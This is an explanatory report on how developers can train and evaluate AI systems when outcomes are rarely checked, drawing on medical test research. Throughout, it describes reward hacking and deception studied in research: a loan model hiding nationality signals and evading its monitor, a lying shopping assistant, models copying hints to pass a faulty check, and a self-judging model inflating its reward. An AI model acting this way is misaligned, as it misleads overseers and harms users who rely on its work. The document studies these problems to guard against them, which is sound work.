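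A developer can also let a reward count toward a few earlier steps instead of none. On the grid, this generally made the program better at the task but more likely to cheat. Because of these drawbacks, Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend MONA for early 2025 models, except where a developer can't tolerate even rare hidden failures. They advised better monitoring first, but warned against training a model on the monitor's verdicts, because their loan model learned to evade its monitor when trained that way.

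### Which mistake is the developer more afraid of?

Liang and colleagues don't trust evaluators' foresight because the model can influence it, while Farquhar and colleagues rely on that foresight and try to remove the model's incentive to exploit it. Each method would probably fail on the test used for the other.

MONA wouldn't stop the shopping assistant from lying. A recommendation is a single step, and an overseer who approves it before seeing the product can believe the claim about 8K resolution just as a customer can. Farquhar and colleagues accept that their method doesn't address single-step tricks, including sycophancy, and say developers need other tools for those.

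Hindsight wouldn't stop the loan model from using nationality, because an evaluator who saw that its decisions matched the records would rate it highly. Farquhar and colleagues tested something close to this by rewarding each summary according to the decision that a fixed copy of the model made from it. The hidden signals came back, even though no reward passed between the steps. The researchers cite this result as a reason to prefer foresight for future models that are more capable than people.

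Their objection is strongest where the result leaves out something that matters. In the loan task, matching the records looked like success only to someone who couldn't see the unfairness behind it. In the shop, the result was a good guide because the customer cared mostly about whether the television had the right feature. Hindsight feedback therefore suits advice about a single decision whose consequences are easy to check and hard to fake, such as choosing a product or a course, but is a poor fit for tasks where a bad method can produce a good-looking result.

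MONA suits longer work in which early steps can corrupt later checks, if an expert can judge a plan before anyone carries it out. For example, an AI system might design an experiment and then analyse the data. If the system were rewarded only for the final result, it could learn to design experiments that are easy to pass. An overseer who approved the design on its merits would remove that incentive, but could also reject a good design because it looked strange.

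Overseers could hire a research team to help with these predictions, or open a prediction market in which traders bet on how useful a step will be. But traders who noticed the hidden nationality in a loan summary would bet on a high reward without saying why, and the overseer would end up approving the trick. Farquhar and colleagues therefore rank this as riskier than the overseer's own judgement, though safer than simulating the result.

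Both methods fail on some tasks. A model that advises on a career change could mislead an overseer in a single conversation, and no simulator can reliably predict the user's next ten years. But overseers' approvals and simulated results are both forecasts, so a developer who records them as probabilities and follows some users for long enough can use a proper scoring rule to find out which were more accurate.

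## What can be learned when only some outcomes are ever checked?

A developer who wants to know how a model's advice turned out has to decide which users to follow. People who still use the service a year later are the easiest to reach, but they may be the people the advice helped. In that case, the known outcomes will be better than the unknown ones.

Outcomes can also mislead because somebody acted on the judgement. For example, doctors who treat a lung tumour never learn how it would have developed untreated. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) calls this an *intervention effect* and distinguishes it from missing outcomes. Checking more cases can make up for missing outcomes, but not for intervention effects.

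### Counting the patients a test missed

Suppose 1,000 people take a test for a disease that 100 of them have. The test catches 60 of the 100 and wrongly flags 90 healthy people. Doctors then examine all 150 people who tested positive, but only a random tenth of the 850 who tested negative, thoroughly enough to settle whether each is ill.

| Group | Ill | Healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Positive result, all examined | 60 | 90 |
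| Negative result, examined | 4 | 81 |
| Negative result, not examined | 36 | 729 |

The test's sensitivity, the share of ill people it catches, is 60%. Its specificity, the share of healthy people it clears, is 810/900, or 90%. But among the people doctors examined, sensitivity appears to be 60/64, or 94%, and specificity 81/171, or 47%. A researcher who used only these people would conclude that the test rarely misses the disease but often raises false alarms, when the reverse is true.

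This is the verification bias that misled the pneumonia doctors, and it also affects error rates from autopsies. Begg and Greenes published a simple correction in 1983. The researcher counts each examined person with a negative result ten times, because each represents ten people. The four ill people become 40 and the 81 healthy people become 810, which gives the true sensitivity and specificity.

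Researchers have often overlooked verification bias. According to *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy*, one review found it in 54% of 112 studies from major medical journals. Another found that 26% of 145 studies from 1976 to 1980 had it without their authors recognising it.

### When the correction fails

The corrected figure depends heavily on a few missed cases. Chance could easily have put two or six ill people among the 85 instead of four, which would make the corrected sensitivity 75% or 50%, respectively. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, simulated screening studies of 5,000 people in which doctors checked only a tenth. The corrected estimates of the test's overall accuracy were about as precise as those from a study of 100 people in which doctors checked everyone. Cronin and Vickers also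 re-examined a real study that reported a corrected sensitivity of 100% for a cervical cancer test. Its researchers had found no missed cases among the women they checked, and finding one would have lowered the figure to 70%.

The correction also requires the examined patients to be typical of everyone with the same test result. If doctors had chosen which people with negative results to examine by who looked unwell, they might have found 12 ill people among the 85. Counting each of them ten times would give 120 missed cases and a sensitivity of 33%. When the records include the symptoms that influenced doctors' choices, researchers can estimate each missing result from similar patients. But de Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues point out in *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* that the data cannot show whether the choices also depended on something unrecorded, such as a doctor's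 impression of the patient. Researchers can only calculate how much such an influence would change the answer.

Weighting can't help if doctors never check a certain kind of case. When a scan for spreading cancer shows nothing, for example, surgeons don't know where to take a biopsy. Researchers sometimes use a weaker check for such patients, but this can hide errors. In one study of a test for broken elbows, researchers planned to X-ray patients with positive results and telephone the others a week or so later, but 181 patients with negative results had X-rays anyway. When de Groot and colleagues used those X-rays to correct the results, the share of negative results that were right fell below the 97% the test needed.

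### When acting on a warning hides the danger

Suppose a hospital immediately treats all 1,000 patients who arrive with a certain symptom, and 20 of them die. Without treatment, 200 would have died. A model trained on these records learns that the symptom carries a 2% risk of death and may recommend sending such patients home. Weighting the records to account for missing outcomes can't correct this error, because the hospital knows all 1,000 outcomes. It would need outcomes from similar patients who weren't treated to learn how dangerous the symptom is without treatment.

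An AI system that warns of server failures could have the same problem. If engineers respond to a warning by fixing the server, it doesn't fail, and an automatic check may record the warning as a false alarm. Training on that record would penalise the system for its most useful warnings. The doctor who spread typhoid while examining his patients had the opposite problem, because his actions made his predictions come true.

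### Defendants and proposals that never get a chance

The decisions of judges, banks and employers also determine which outcomes they see. Machine learning researchers call this the *selective labels problem*, and *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) describes verification bias as a closely related problem in medicine. Lakkaraju and colleagues formalised the selective labels problem in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), and Kleinberg and colleagues studied it further in 2018. For example, a court that wants to know whether a model would make better bail decisions than its judges has no outcome data for the defendants the judges kept in jail. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, points out that the evaluation data come from the same decision system that people want to improve.

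Lakkaraju and colleagues' solution, which they call *contraction*, uses the fact that some judges are more lenient than others. Suppose a lenient judge releases 900 of 1,000 defendants and a strict one releases 700 of another 1,000. The model ranks the 900 by risk, and the researchers remove the 200 with the highest risk. The court knows whether each of the remaining 700 returned for trial, because the lenient judge released them all. The researchers can then compare how many of these 700 failed to return with how many of the strict judge's 700 did.

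The comparison is fair only if both judges get similar defendants, and it can't test a model that would release more people than the most lenient judge did. Judges may also notice things in court that aren't in the model's data. In that case, researchers may only be able to narrow the model's performance down to a range, according to *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026).

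De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections often fail even when the records contain everything the experts knew, because past decisions can leave some kinds of cases with no recorded outcomes. They suggest using the experts' decisions in place of the missing outcomes where experts consistently agree. This gives a model more data to learn from, but the model would also learn any mistake the experts share.

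The same difficulty arises when an AI system proposes experiments. Suppose it makes 1,000 proposals, a research team runs the 100 that the team likes most, and 50 of them work. If 5% of the other 900 would also have worked, the team has passed over 45 good ideas, almost as many as it found. A developer who gives every rejected proposal a reward of zero penalises those 45 along with the bad ones, which trains the model to propose what the team already likes.

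The team could run a random 90 of the 900 rejected proposals. It would expect four or five to work, and counting each success ten times would give a rough estimate of how many good ideas it had rejected. The developer could weight the rewards in the same way, though a single lucky result would then have ten times its usual influence on training.

Decisions can also change who applies. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* studies a lender or school whose published model changes the mix of applicants, but which sees outcomes only for the applicants it accepts. Outcomes for last year's accepted applicants may then be a poor guide even to how this year's accepted applicants will do.

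### What 300 random checks can establish

An audit is a check thorough enough to settle whether a piece of work was right. For example, an expert might spend a day rerunning an analysis that an automatic check approved in a second. If the developer chooses which cases to audit at random, the audited cases will differ from the rest only by chance.

If 1% of a model's answers are wrong, the chance of finding no errors in 300 random audits is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A developer who finds none can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. After *n* audits without an error, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is about 3/*n*, so showing that fewer than one answer in 10,000 is wrong takes about 30,000 audits without an error.

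Finding no errors in 300 audits puts the same upper limit of about 1% on the error rate whether the model has written 30,000 answers or 30 million, but with 30 million answers, that could still mean 300,000 errors. The limit applies only to the average over all answers. If 5% of the questions are medical, about 15 of the 300 audits will cover them, and finding no errors in 15 audits shows only that the error rate is below about 18%. If auditors notice only half of all errors, the overall limit doubles to about 2%.

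Developers can audit suspicious answers more often than others and still estimate the overall error rate. They could check half of the suspicious answers and 1% of the rest, then count each result from the first group twice and each result from the second 100 times. Every answer needs some chance of an audit, and the developer has to know what that chance was. The estimate could be very noisy, because one error found among the rarely audited answers would count as 100 errors.

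### Using audits to correct a cheap judge

A few hundred audits can measure an error rate, but they provide very little reward signal for thousands of training updates. Developers can instead score everything with an AI judge and use the audits to correct for the judge's errors. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) developed a method for this in *Prediction-Powered Inference*.

Suppose an AI judge approves 80% of 10,000 answers. Experts audit another 400, chosen at random from the same source. The judge approves 82% of these, but the experts find that only 68% are right. The judge's approval rate is therefore 14 points too high, and the corrected estimate for the 10,000 answers is 80 − 14 = 66%. In symbols, where *f* is the judge's score (1 for approval and 0 for rejection) and *Y* is the audited result:

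estimate = average of f over the unaudited answers − average of (f − Y) over the audited answers

This estimate is right on average even if the judge is bad, but a better judge makes it more precise. With the 400 audits alone, the margin of error would be about 4.6 percentage points. If the judge disagrees with the experts on 18% of answers, as it might in this example, the correction reduces the margin only to about 4.0 points. A judge that disagreed on 6% would reduce it to about 2.5 points.

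The audited answers have to come from the same mix as the unaudited ones, although Angelopoulos and colleagues extend the method to some cases where they don't. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most applications to AI evaluation also assume that developers choose which cases to audit without regard to earlier results. A developer who focuses audits where errors have already turned up needs a version of the method designed for that. During training, the model's answers also change as it learns, so a correction based on earlier answers may not fit the errors the judge makes on new ones.

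*ABC-Align* (Frankel, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar correction to training, using human labels instead of audits. Each update uses AI labels for a large batch of examples and human labels for a small one. The paper shows that if an update fully corrects the AI's bias, the number of human labels normally sets a minimum on its random error, however many AI labels are added. The method therefore applies only part of the correction when the AI labels seem accurate. If it applies 60%, for instance, 40% of the bias remains but the update is less noisy.

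The reported results are better than those of earlier methods when human labels are scarce, with models of up to 3 billion parameters. The remaining bias could be more dangerous in a long training run, where a model has time to learn which of the judge's mistakes earn it a reward.

### Training a model on a faulty check

In Moya, Thornley and Lin's *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a model trains by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), using an automatic check that passes every right answer but also some wrong ones. Suppose that during training the share of answers that pass rises from 60% to 80%, while the share of passing answers that are wrong rises from 20% to 50%. The reward goes up, but the share of all answers that are right falls from 48% to 40%.

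Moya and colleagues identify two forces that affect this shift. First, wrong answers that pass earn the same reward as right ones, so they influence each update more as they become more common. Second, a change that makes right answers more likely than rejected ones may make wrong answers that pass even more likely. This second force can also work in the other direction and limit the errors.

The researchers prove that a developer can't reliably detect the problem from the training record alone. Two tasks could have the same model, the same check and the same check results, even if every passing answer is right in one task and half are wrong in the other. Their training records would be identical, so a monitor that uses only the record must raise the alarm for both tasks or neither. For the same reason, no adjustment based only on the record can guarantee fewer errors without losing any right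 answers. The proof doesn't rule out monitors that use other knowledge of the task, such as what a proper solution must contain.

Audits provide the missing information. Moya and colleagues' correction works like this:

1. Audit a random share of the answers that passed. If the share is a quarter, count each error four times.
2. Estimate which change to the model's parameters would make these errors more common.
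3. Remove the part of that change that would affect the overall pass rate.
4. Move the parameters in the opposite direction to what remains, in addition to the normal training update.

The correction barely changes the pass rate, so when fewer wrong answers pass, more right ones do. The mathematical guarantee holds only if the audits cover all the errors and the correction is strong enough to outweigh the pressure from the faulty reward. Partial audits can also work if they push the model in roughly the same direction as full audits would.

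The researchers tested this on Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model. The model had to replace six digits with pairs of digits according to a rule, but they checked only the last pair. Each prompt also contained a hint with the correct last pair but an earlier mistake, so copying the hint always earned the reward. The table shows averages over five training runs.

| Training | Answers that passed | Answers that were right |
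|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 69.5% | 30.5% |
| Faulty check alone | 99.4% | 2.2% |
| With correction, all passes audited | 98.9% | 97.2% |
| With correction, a quarter audited | 99.5% | 95.2% |
| Without step 3, all passes audited | 99.7% | 98.4% |
| Without step 3, a quarter audited | 99.5% | 96.1% |

With the full correction, auditing a quarter of the passes took an average of 72 audits per run, compared with 293 for auditing all of them. Step 3 made no clear difference to the final results, but it sped up learning. When the researchers audited every pass, the full method got 85.0% of answers right after five of the 20 rounds, compared with 65.6% without step 3. The audits themselves prevented the model from learning to copy the hint.

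The task was unusually easy to audit. Wrong answers that passed made up 39% of the model's output before reinforcement learning began, so even a few audits would find many of them. Audits could miss a rarer trick until training had made it common. The audits were also always correct and immediate. For slow work, random audits are most useful when an expensive investigation can settle the question long before the outcome is known.

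Moya and colleagues audit only the answers that pass a check, because they assume the check never rejects a correct answer. That assumption is false for a research team that turns down good proposals, so the team also has to try some of the proposals it rejected.

### The cost of trying what you would normally reject

Suppose a bank earns $100 on each repaid loan and loses $500 on each default. It rejects one group of applicants because it expects 30% of them to default, which would cost it an average of $80 per loan. If the bank is right, lending to 200 of them chosen at random will cost about $16,000. But if only 10% would default, each loan would earn $40 on average, and lending to 5,000 such applicants a year would earn $200,000. The trial is worth its cost to the bank even if the chance that the 10% figure is right is only one in ten.

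The calculation leaves out the harm to borrowers. If the bank's estimate is right, about 60 of the 200 will default on loans it expected them to struggle with. The bank could reduce this harm by making smaller loans or by choosing applicants just below its usual cutoff, but lending to borderline applicants reveals little about those it would firmly reject.

In medicine, checking an outcome can harm the patient. Angiography, which involves injecting dye into the blood vessels, accurately detects blood clots in the lungs but can cause serious complications. De Groot and colleagues report that doctors now consider it unethical for low-risk patients. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a study in which only 57 of 131 patients with normal or nearly normal lung scans had angiography. The researchers judged the other 74 by whether signs of a clot appeared later.

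Withholding a treatment that doctors know works, just to see what happens, is even harder to justify. Researchers can randomise when experts don't know which option is better and patients agree to take part. Courts have less freedom, because releasing a defendant they consider dangerous puts other people at risk without their consent. Comparing lenient and strict judges at least uses decisions that courts have already made.

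How much can be learned about rejected AI proposals depends on what trying them would involve. A developer can run a rejected code change in an isolated copy of the software, which mainly takes computing time. If safety reviewers have rejected an AI-designed drug as probably toxic, nobody should give it to patients to find out whether the reviewers were wrong.

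## Can rubrics, AI judges or agreement replace a missing outcome?

Audits work only if somebody can determine whether the audited work was right, but many illnesses can't be diagnosed with certainty. No single test establishes that a patient has heart failure or dementia, for example, so researchers measuring a new test's accuracy have no certain diagnosis to compare it with. They use one of three substitutes: a panel of experts, a fixed rule for combining several imperfect tests, or a statistical model that infers each test's accuracy from how often the tests agree. AI developers have adopted similar substitutes and run into similar problems.

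### Diagnosis without a definitive test

In some diagnostic research, a panel of experts reads each patient's records and decides on a diagnosis, which researchers then treat as the truth. *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research* (Bertens, Broekhuizen and colleagues, 2013) reviewed 81 such studies. Of the 63 that gave the size of the panel, 29 used only two experts. Only 29 of the 81 explained how they handled disagreements between experts. In about a quarter of the studies, the panel also saw how patients had fared later, so its diagnoses were based partly on late outcomes.

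A panel that sees the new test's result may base its diagnosis on that result, which makes the test look more accurate than it is. Bertens and colleagues found only 23 studies that reported hiding the result. In *Eustachian tube dysfunction*, a study of a disorder of the tube between the ear and the throat, researchers hid the results of all but one of the tests under study from six specialists. They split the specialists into two panels and had both diagnose the same 20 patients, to see whether they agreed.

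A composite standard replaces the panel's discretion with a rule, such as counting patients as ill if either of two tests is positive. The rule is consistent, but it inherits the errors of both tests. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives an example, scaled here to 1,000 people, of whom 200 are ill. The new test being evaluated catches 80% of the ill and wrongly flags 10% of the healthy. Test A catches half of the ill and never flags a healthy person, while test B catches 85% of the ill but also flags 15% of the healthy. The rule counts 305 people as ill, but 120 of them are healthy. The new test flags 160 of those 305 people (148 ill and 12 healthy), so its sensitivity appears to be 52.5% instead of 80%.

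Comparing the new test with test A alone gives the right figure, 80 out of 100, as long as the two tests miss patients for unrelated reasons. If they tend to detect the same patients, the new test could be positive for 96 of the 100 patients test A detects and look much better than it is.

Hui and Walter (1980) found a way to estimate accuracy without deciding who is ill. Their *latent class model* treats illness as a hidden fact that explains the pattern of test results. It needs two tests and two groups of people with different rates of illness, and it assumes that each test is equally accurate in both groups. The chance that both tests are positive, as *Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations* sets out, is:

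Se₁ × Se₂ × p + (1 − Sp₁) × (1 − Sp₂) × (1 − p)

Se is a test's sensitivity, Sp its specificity and p the share of the group that is ill. Similar formulas cover the other combinations of results. Two groups provide six independent proportions, enough to solve for the two sensitivities, two specificities and two rates of illness.

The formula multiplies the two sensitivities, which is correct only if the tests err independently. According to *Evaluation of three 3ABC ELISAs for foot-and-mouth disease non-structural antibodies*, this means that once you know whether an animal is infected, the result of one test shouldn't change what you expect from the other. Each of the two tests in the table correctly identifies 80% of the ill and 90% of the healthy.

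| Errors | Share of group ill | Both positive | Tests disagree | Both negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 50% | 32.5% | 25.0% | 42.5% |
| Independent | 10% | 7.3% | 19.4% | 73.3% |
| Identical | 50% | 45.0% | 0% | 55.0% |
| Identical | 10% | 17.0% | 0% | 83.0% |

The model recovers the correct accuracy of both tests when their errors are independent. If the errors are identical, the tests always give the same result, and the model estimates that both are perfectly accurate and that 45% of one group and 17% of the other are ill.

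Real tests usually share some of their errors. In *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023) explain that severe infections are easier for every test to detect, and that tests with the same mechanism tend to make the same mistakes. In their simulations of 500 people and five tests, wrongly assuming independence biased the estimates. They recommend models that allow for shared errors, and found that these models lose little precision. But *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* points out that the researcher needs to know which tests are likely to err together.

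### How a rubric becomes a reward

A rubric is a composite standard for the quality of an answer. It breaks quality into separate items, and an AI judge marks each one as met or not. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had language models write a rubric of 7 to 20 items for each of about 20,000 medical questions, using reference answers as a guide. Suppose someone asks what to do about chest pain that started an hour ago. With the paper's weights, a short rubric could work like this:

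| Item | Weight | Met? | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the person to call an ambulance (essential) | 1.0 | Yes | 1.0 |
| Lists other warning signs of a heart attack (important) | 0.7 | No | 0 |
| Uses plain language (optional) | 0.3 | Yes | 0.3 |
| Avoids advising the person to wait (pitfall) | 0.9 | Yes | 0.9 |

The reward is the points earned divided by the total weight, 2.2/2.9, or 0.76. Gunjal and colleagues got slightly better results by showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single score from 1 to 10.

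One test of the method used HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with rubrics written by doctors. A small model trained on a judge's overall impression scored 23.9% on 1,000 conversations kept out of training. Training with AI-written rubrics raised this to 35.9%, about the same as with the doctors' own rubrics (34.8%). When the AI wrote rubrics without reference answers to guide it, the score was 32.0%, so about a third of the gain came from knowledge that people had already supplied in those answers.

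In the paper's main comparison, the same model, GPT-4o-mini, provided the rewards and marked the HealthBench answers. Some of the gain could therefore come from learning what that judge scores highly. Scores also improved on a multiple-choice science test, which doesn't need a judge. The relative gain there was at most 7%, compared with up to 31% on HealthBench.

### What doctors agree on

HealthBench items are worth between −10 and 10 points. According to *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026), harmful content subtracts points, so a single conversation can score below zero. Suppose a rubric gives 7 points for recommending urgent care and 5 for asking about other medicines, and subtracts 8 for suggesting an unsafe dose. An answer that recommends urgent care but also suggests the unsafe dose scores (7 − 8)/12, or about −8%. The final score is the average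 over all conversations, with a minimum of zero.

To check the AI judge, doctors marked some of the same items. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 of these marks and found that doctors disagreed in 22.5% of cases. The AI judge agreed with doctors about as well as they agreed with each other. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) repeated the comparison on 3,000 cases and got almost the same agreement score as HealthBench's creator, OpenAI (0.707 and 0.709, where 1 is perfect).

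A doctor's identity explained only 2.4% of the variation in marks, so differences in strictness were not the main reason for the disagreement. Missing context or ambiguous wording in the conversation more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while real medical uncertainty made no difference. Better-written test cases might therefore improve agreement a little. However, a judge that agrees with doctors also repeats any mistakes they share, and nobody followed patients to see whether high-scoring advice made them healthier.

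### A judge that always approves

Some instructions, such as a word limit or a ban on commas, are easy to check with a program. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) used them to compare an AI judge's rewards with the program's results. Another model turned each request into a checklist, and the reward was the share of items that the judge marked as met, so an answer judged to meet two of three items earned 2/3. Training with a separate, fixed judge raised a model's score on an instruction-following test from 73.9% to 85.0%, while training with the program raised it to 88.9%.

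The results were very different when the model in training also acted as the judge, because it could raise its reward by approving more answers instead of writing better ones. After 400 steps, its true score had fallen to 55.1% even though its measured reward had risen. The researchers prevented this collapse by training the judge on examples with known labels and penalising it for approving items in answers that had failed. Even then, the score reached only 77.0%. Without the program's checks, nobody could have detected the problem from the reward.

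### Higher scores for worse answers

A separate judge can also be exploited. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical and scientific questions and had three stronger AI judges re-mark the answers. Every 25 training steps, they examined the rubric items that the model had newly started to earn credit for. When the model was trained with a weak judge, all three stronger judges rejected a growing share of this new credit, rising from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With a better judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28%. The weak judge often gave full credit for half of a two-part requirement, or accepted a related idea as the one the rubric asked for.

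Using a better judge didn't fix the rubrics. The three stronger judges preferred the trained medical model's answers on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when they compared answers without it. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers had become more complete (+1.07) but less factually correct (−0.85) and much less concise (−2.91). About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, and less than 9% rewarded avoiding errors or other faults, so the model could raise its score by writing more.

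The judges without a rubric are also AI models and may have their own biases, but the number of incorrect claims also rose during training. HealthBench scores kept improving under the better judge, but this is only modestly reassuring because about three-quarters of the weight in HealthBench's rubrics also goes to including something.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted biases in a judge to measure the damage. With an ordinary judge, training raised a small model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4. When the judge also gave a bonus to answers that praised themselves, training lowered the score to 36.1. Models exploited six of the eight planted biases, in one case within 70 steps and in others only after more than 450. They usually found a bias sooner if the feature it favoured was already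 common in good answers.

Hiding part of the rubric makes it harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) removes a random selection of items at each training step, and removing 30% to 50% worked best. This can stop a model from relying on a few easy items, but it doesn't make up for a requirement that the rubric's writers forgot.

AI judges have biases that nobody planted. Wang and colleagues cite earlier research in which judges favoured long or flattering answers. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), by the research group Epoch AI, reports that recent models tested on the group's own research tasks also preferred their own output to better human work. A developer who let such a model choose between the two would discard the better examples.

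AI judges also confuse matching a source with being correct. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *From Faithfulness to Correctness*, give the example of an answer saying that George Orwell wrote *1984* in 1949. The answer seems to match a document that says the book was published in 1949, but Orwell wrote it in 1948. They trained a judge to consider separately whether a sentence matches the source and whether it is correct, but the judge's score for finding incorrect sentences rose only from 0.32 to 0.34 on a scale from 0 to 1.

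### Rewarding agreement

A developer can also train a model without an answer key by asking it the same question many times and rewarding its most common answer. Suppose the model solves an algebra problem correctly 60% of the time, but on a geometry problem it gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 50% of the time. This training would make it solve the algebra problem reliably, but would also teach it to give that wrong answer to the geometry problem consistently.

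Voting among different models has the same weakness. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

Developers can instead reward coherence across many questions. The model labels a large set of claims, and training favours labels that don't contradict each other and are easy to predict from the others. For example, if the model labels essay A as better than B and B as better than C, it should also label A as better than C. This may help a model apply what it has learned more consistently, but a model that ranked essays only by length would also pass this test perfectly.

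Forecasts can contradict each other too. Suppose a model gives a 70% chance that a bill will pass and, when asked separately, a 50% chance that it won't. They can't both be right, because they add up to 120%. If the model bet on its forecasts, someone could sell it a ticket for 70 cents that pays $1 if the bill passes and another for 50 cents that pays $1 if it doesn't. The seller would collect $1.20 and pay out $1 whether or not the bill passed.

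Taking ten points off each forecast gives 60% and 40%. The combined Brier penalty then falls from 0.34 to 0.32 if the bill passes, and from 0.74 to 0.72 if it doesn't. The correction improves the score either way, so it can be made before the vote. But the improvement is small, and forecasts of 95% and 5% pass the consistency check even if the bill has no chance. Answering 50% to every question also passes, and a reward for consistency alone could teach a model to do that. Developers would need to combine the consistency reward with another, such as scores on events that have already resolved.

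### Paying people to predict each other

*Peer prediction* rewards people for reports that help to predict what others will report. Suppose that half of all products are good and that each reviewer forms the right impression of a product 80% of the time. If one reviewer has a good impression, the probability that another does too is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%. If the first has a bad impression, it is 32%. The scheme treats a report of "good" as a 68% forecast that the next reviewer will also report "good", treats "bad" as a 32% forecast of the same event, and scores the forecast with the Brier score. If the other reviewers are honest, a reviewer with a good impression has an expected penalty of 0.22 for reporting it truthfully and 0.35 for lying.

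Reviewers can do even better by all reporting "good" every time, which cuts the penalty to 0.10. Some versions prevent this by paying reviewers their rate of agreement about the same product minus their rate of agreement about different products. Honest reviewers then earn 0.68 − 0.50 = 0.18 on average, and those who always report "good" earn nothing. But these versions can still pay more for a shared bias than for honest reports. If half of the products have attractive packaging and reviewers judge only by that, they agree every time about the same product and half the time about different ones, so they earn 0.50, almost three times as much as honest reviewers.

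A *self-resolving market* applies a similar idea to forecasts. Traders give probabilities one after another until the market closes at a random point, and the final probability stands in for the outcome. The last traders get a fixed fee because there are no later forecasts to score them against. The others earn more the closer they moved the market to the final probability. With the log score, a trader who moves the market from 50% to 70% gains 0.17 if it ends at 80% and loses 0.34 if it ends at 20%. This rewards traders for revealing evidence that later traders will find convincing. A trader who has sound evidence but expects others to dismiss it would expect to lose money by acting on it.

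### How often AI judges make the same mistakes

Panels, votes, consistency checks and peer prediction can all reveal disagreement, but none can detect an error that all the judges share. They are therefore less useful the more often AI models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions with three wrong options each, two models that were both wrong chose the same option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when different companies had made them. An AI judge that shares a model's mistake marks the wrong answer as right, so judges tended to overrate weaker models, especially those from their own company.

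By a standard estimate, *n* judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ are equivalent to n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, making them equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. The panel's unanimous answers were right 90.9% of the time. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors. However, Kohli treated the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer, so some of these errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences.

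Newer models are more accurate but no more independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better of two answers. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and all three were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be. By the formula, the three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. Some of the overlap could come from wrong labels in the test, because judges who answered those items correctly would all be marked wrong.

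Adding five small open models to a panel of six leading ones made it equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, up from 1.9, because small and large models tend to make different mistakes. But the majority vote's accuracy rose only from 90.0% to 91.5%, still below the 93.3% that GPT, Claude and Grok reached by themselves.

Research on medical tests suggests looking for checks that fail for different reasons. Keddie and colleagues re-analysed data on melioidosis, a bacterial infection, from four blood tests for antibodies and a culture, which is an attempt to grow the bacteria in a laboratory. The antibody tests are likely to share errors with each other, but much less likely to share them with the culture. Similarly, an AI developer might learn more from rerunning a model's calculation than from asking another model to read it. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples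 to find out which judges on a panel make the same mistakes. The answers to those examples have to come from outside the panel, for instance from random audits.

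## Can debate or training on easier tasks reach work nobody can check?

Suppose a company must decide whether a new AI system is safe to release. Releasing it would eventually show whether it is safe, but a dangerous system could do harm before anyone can correct the mistake. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* describes a trade-off between direct feedback and safe feedback. Researchers can safely test a drug on cells in a dish, but the cells may not respond as a patient would. Testing the drug on patients is more direct, but could kill them. A firm that trains an AI to trade can move gradually from safe to direct feedback by starting with a virtual account and then risking real money. For a system that could cause a catastrophe, there may be no test that is both safe and direct enough.

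Companies therefore rely on indirect evidence, such as whether the system lies in a staged scenario, and someone has to judge what that evidence implies. AI systems already do part of this research and may soon do most of it, so developers need a way to train them to make judgements that nobody can check.

### How good research could give a wrong answer

Bowkis and colleagues examine a plan in which each generation of AI helps determine whether the next one is safe. They argue that the plan could end in disaster even if the AI isn't *scheming* (covertly pursuing a goal of its own), because the research could contain errors that nobody notices, or people could combine correct findings badly.

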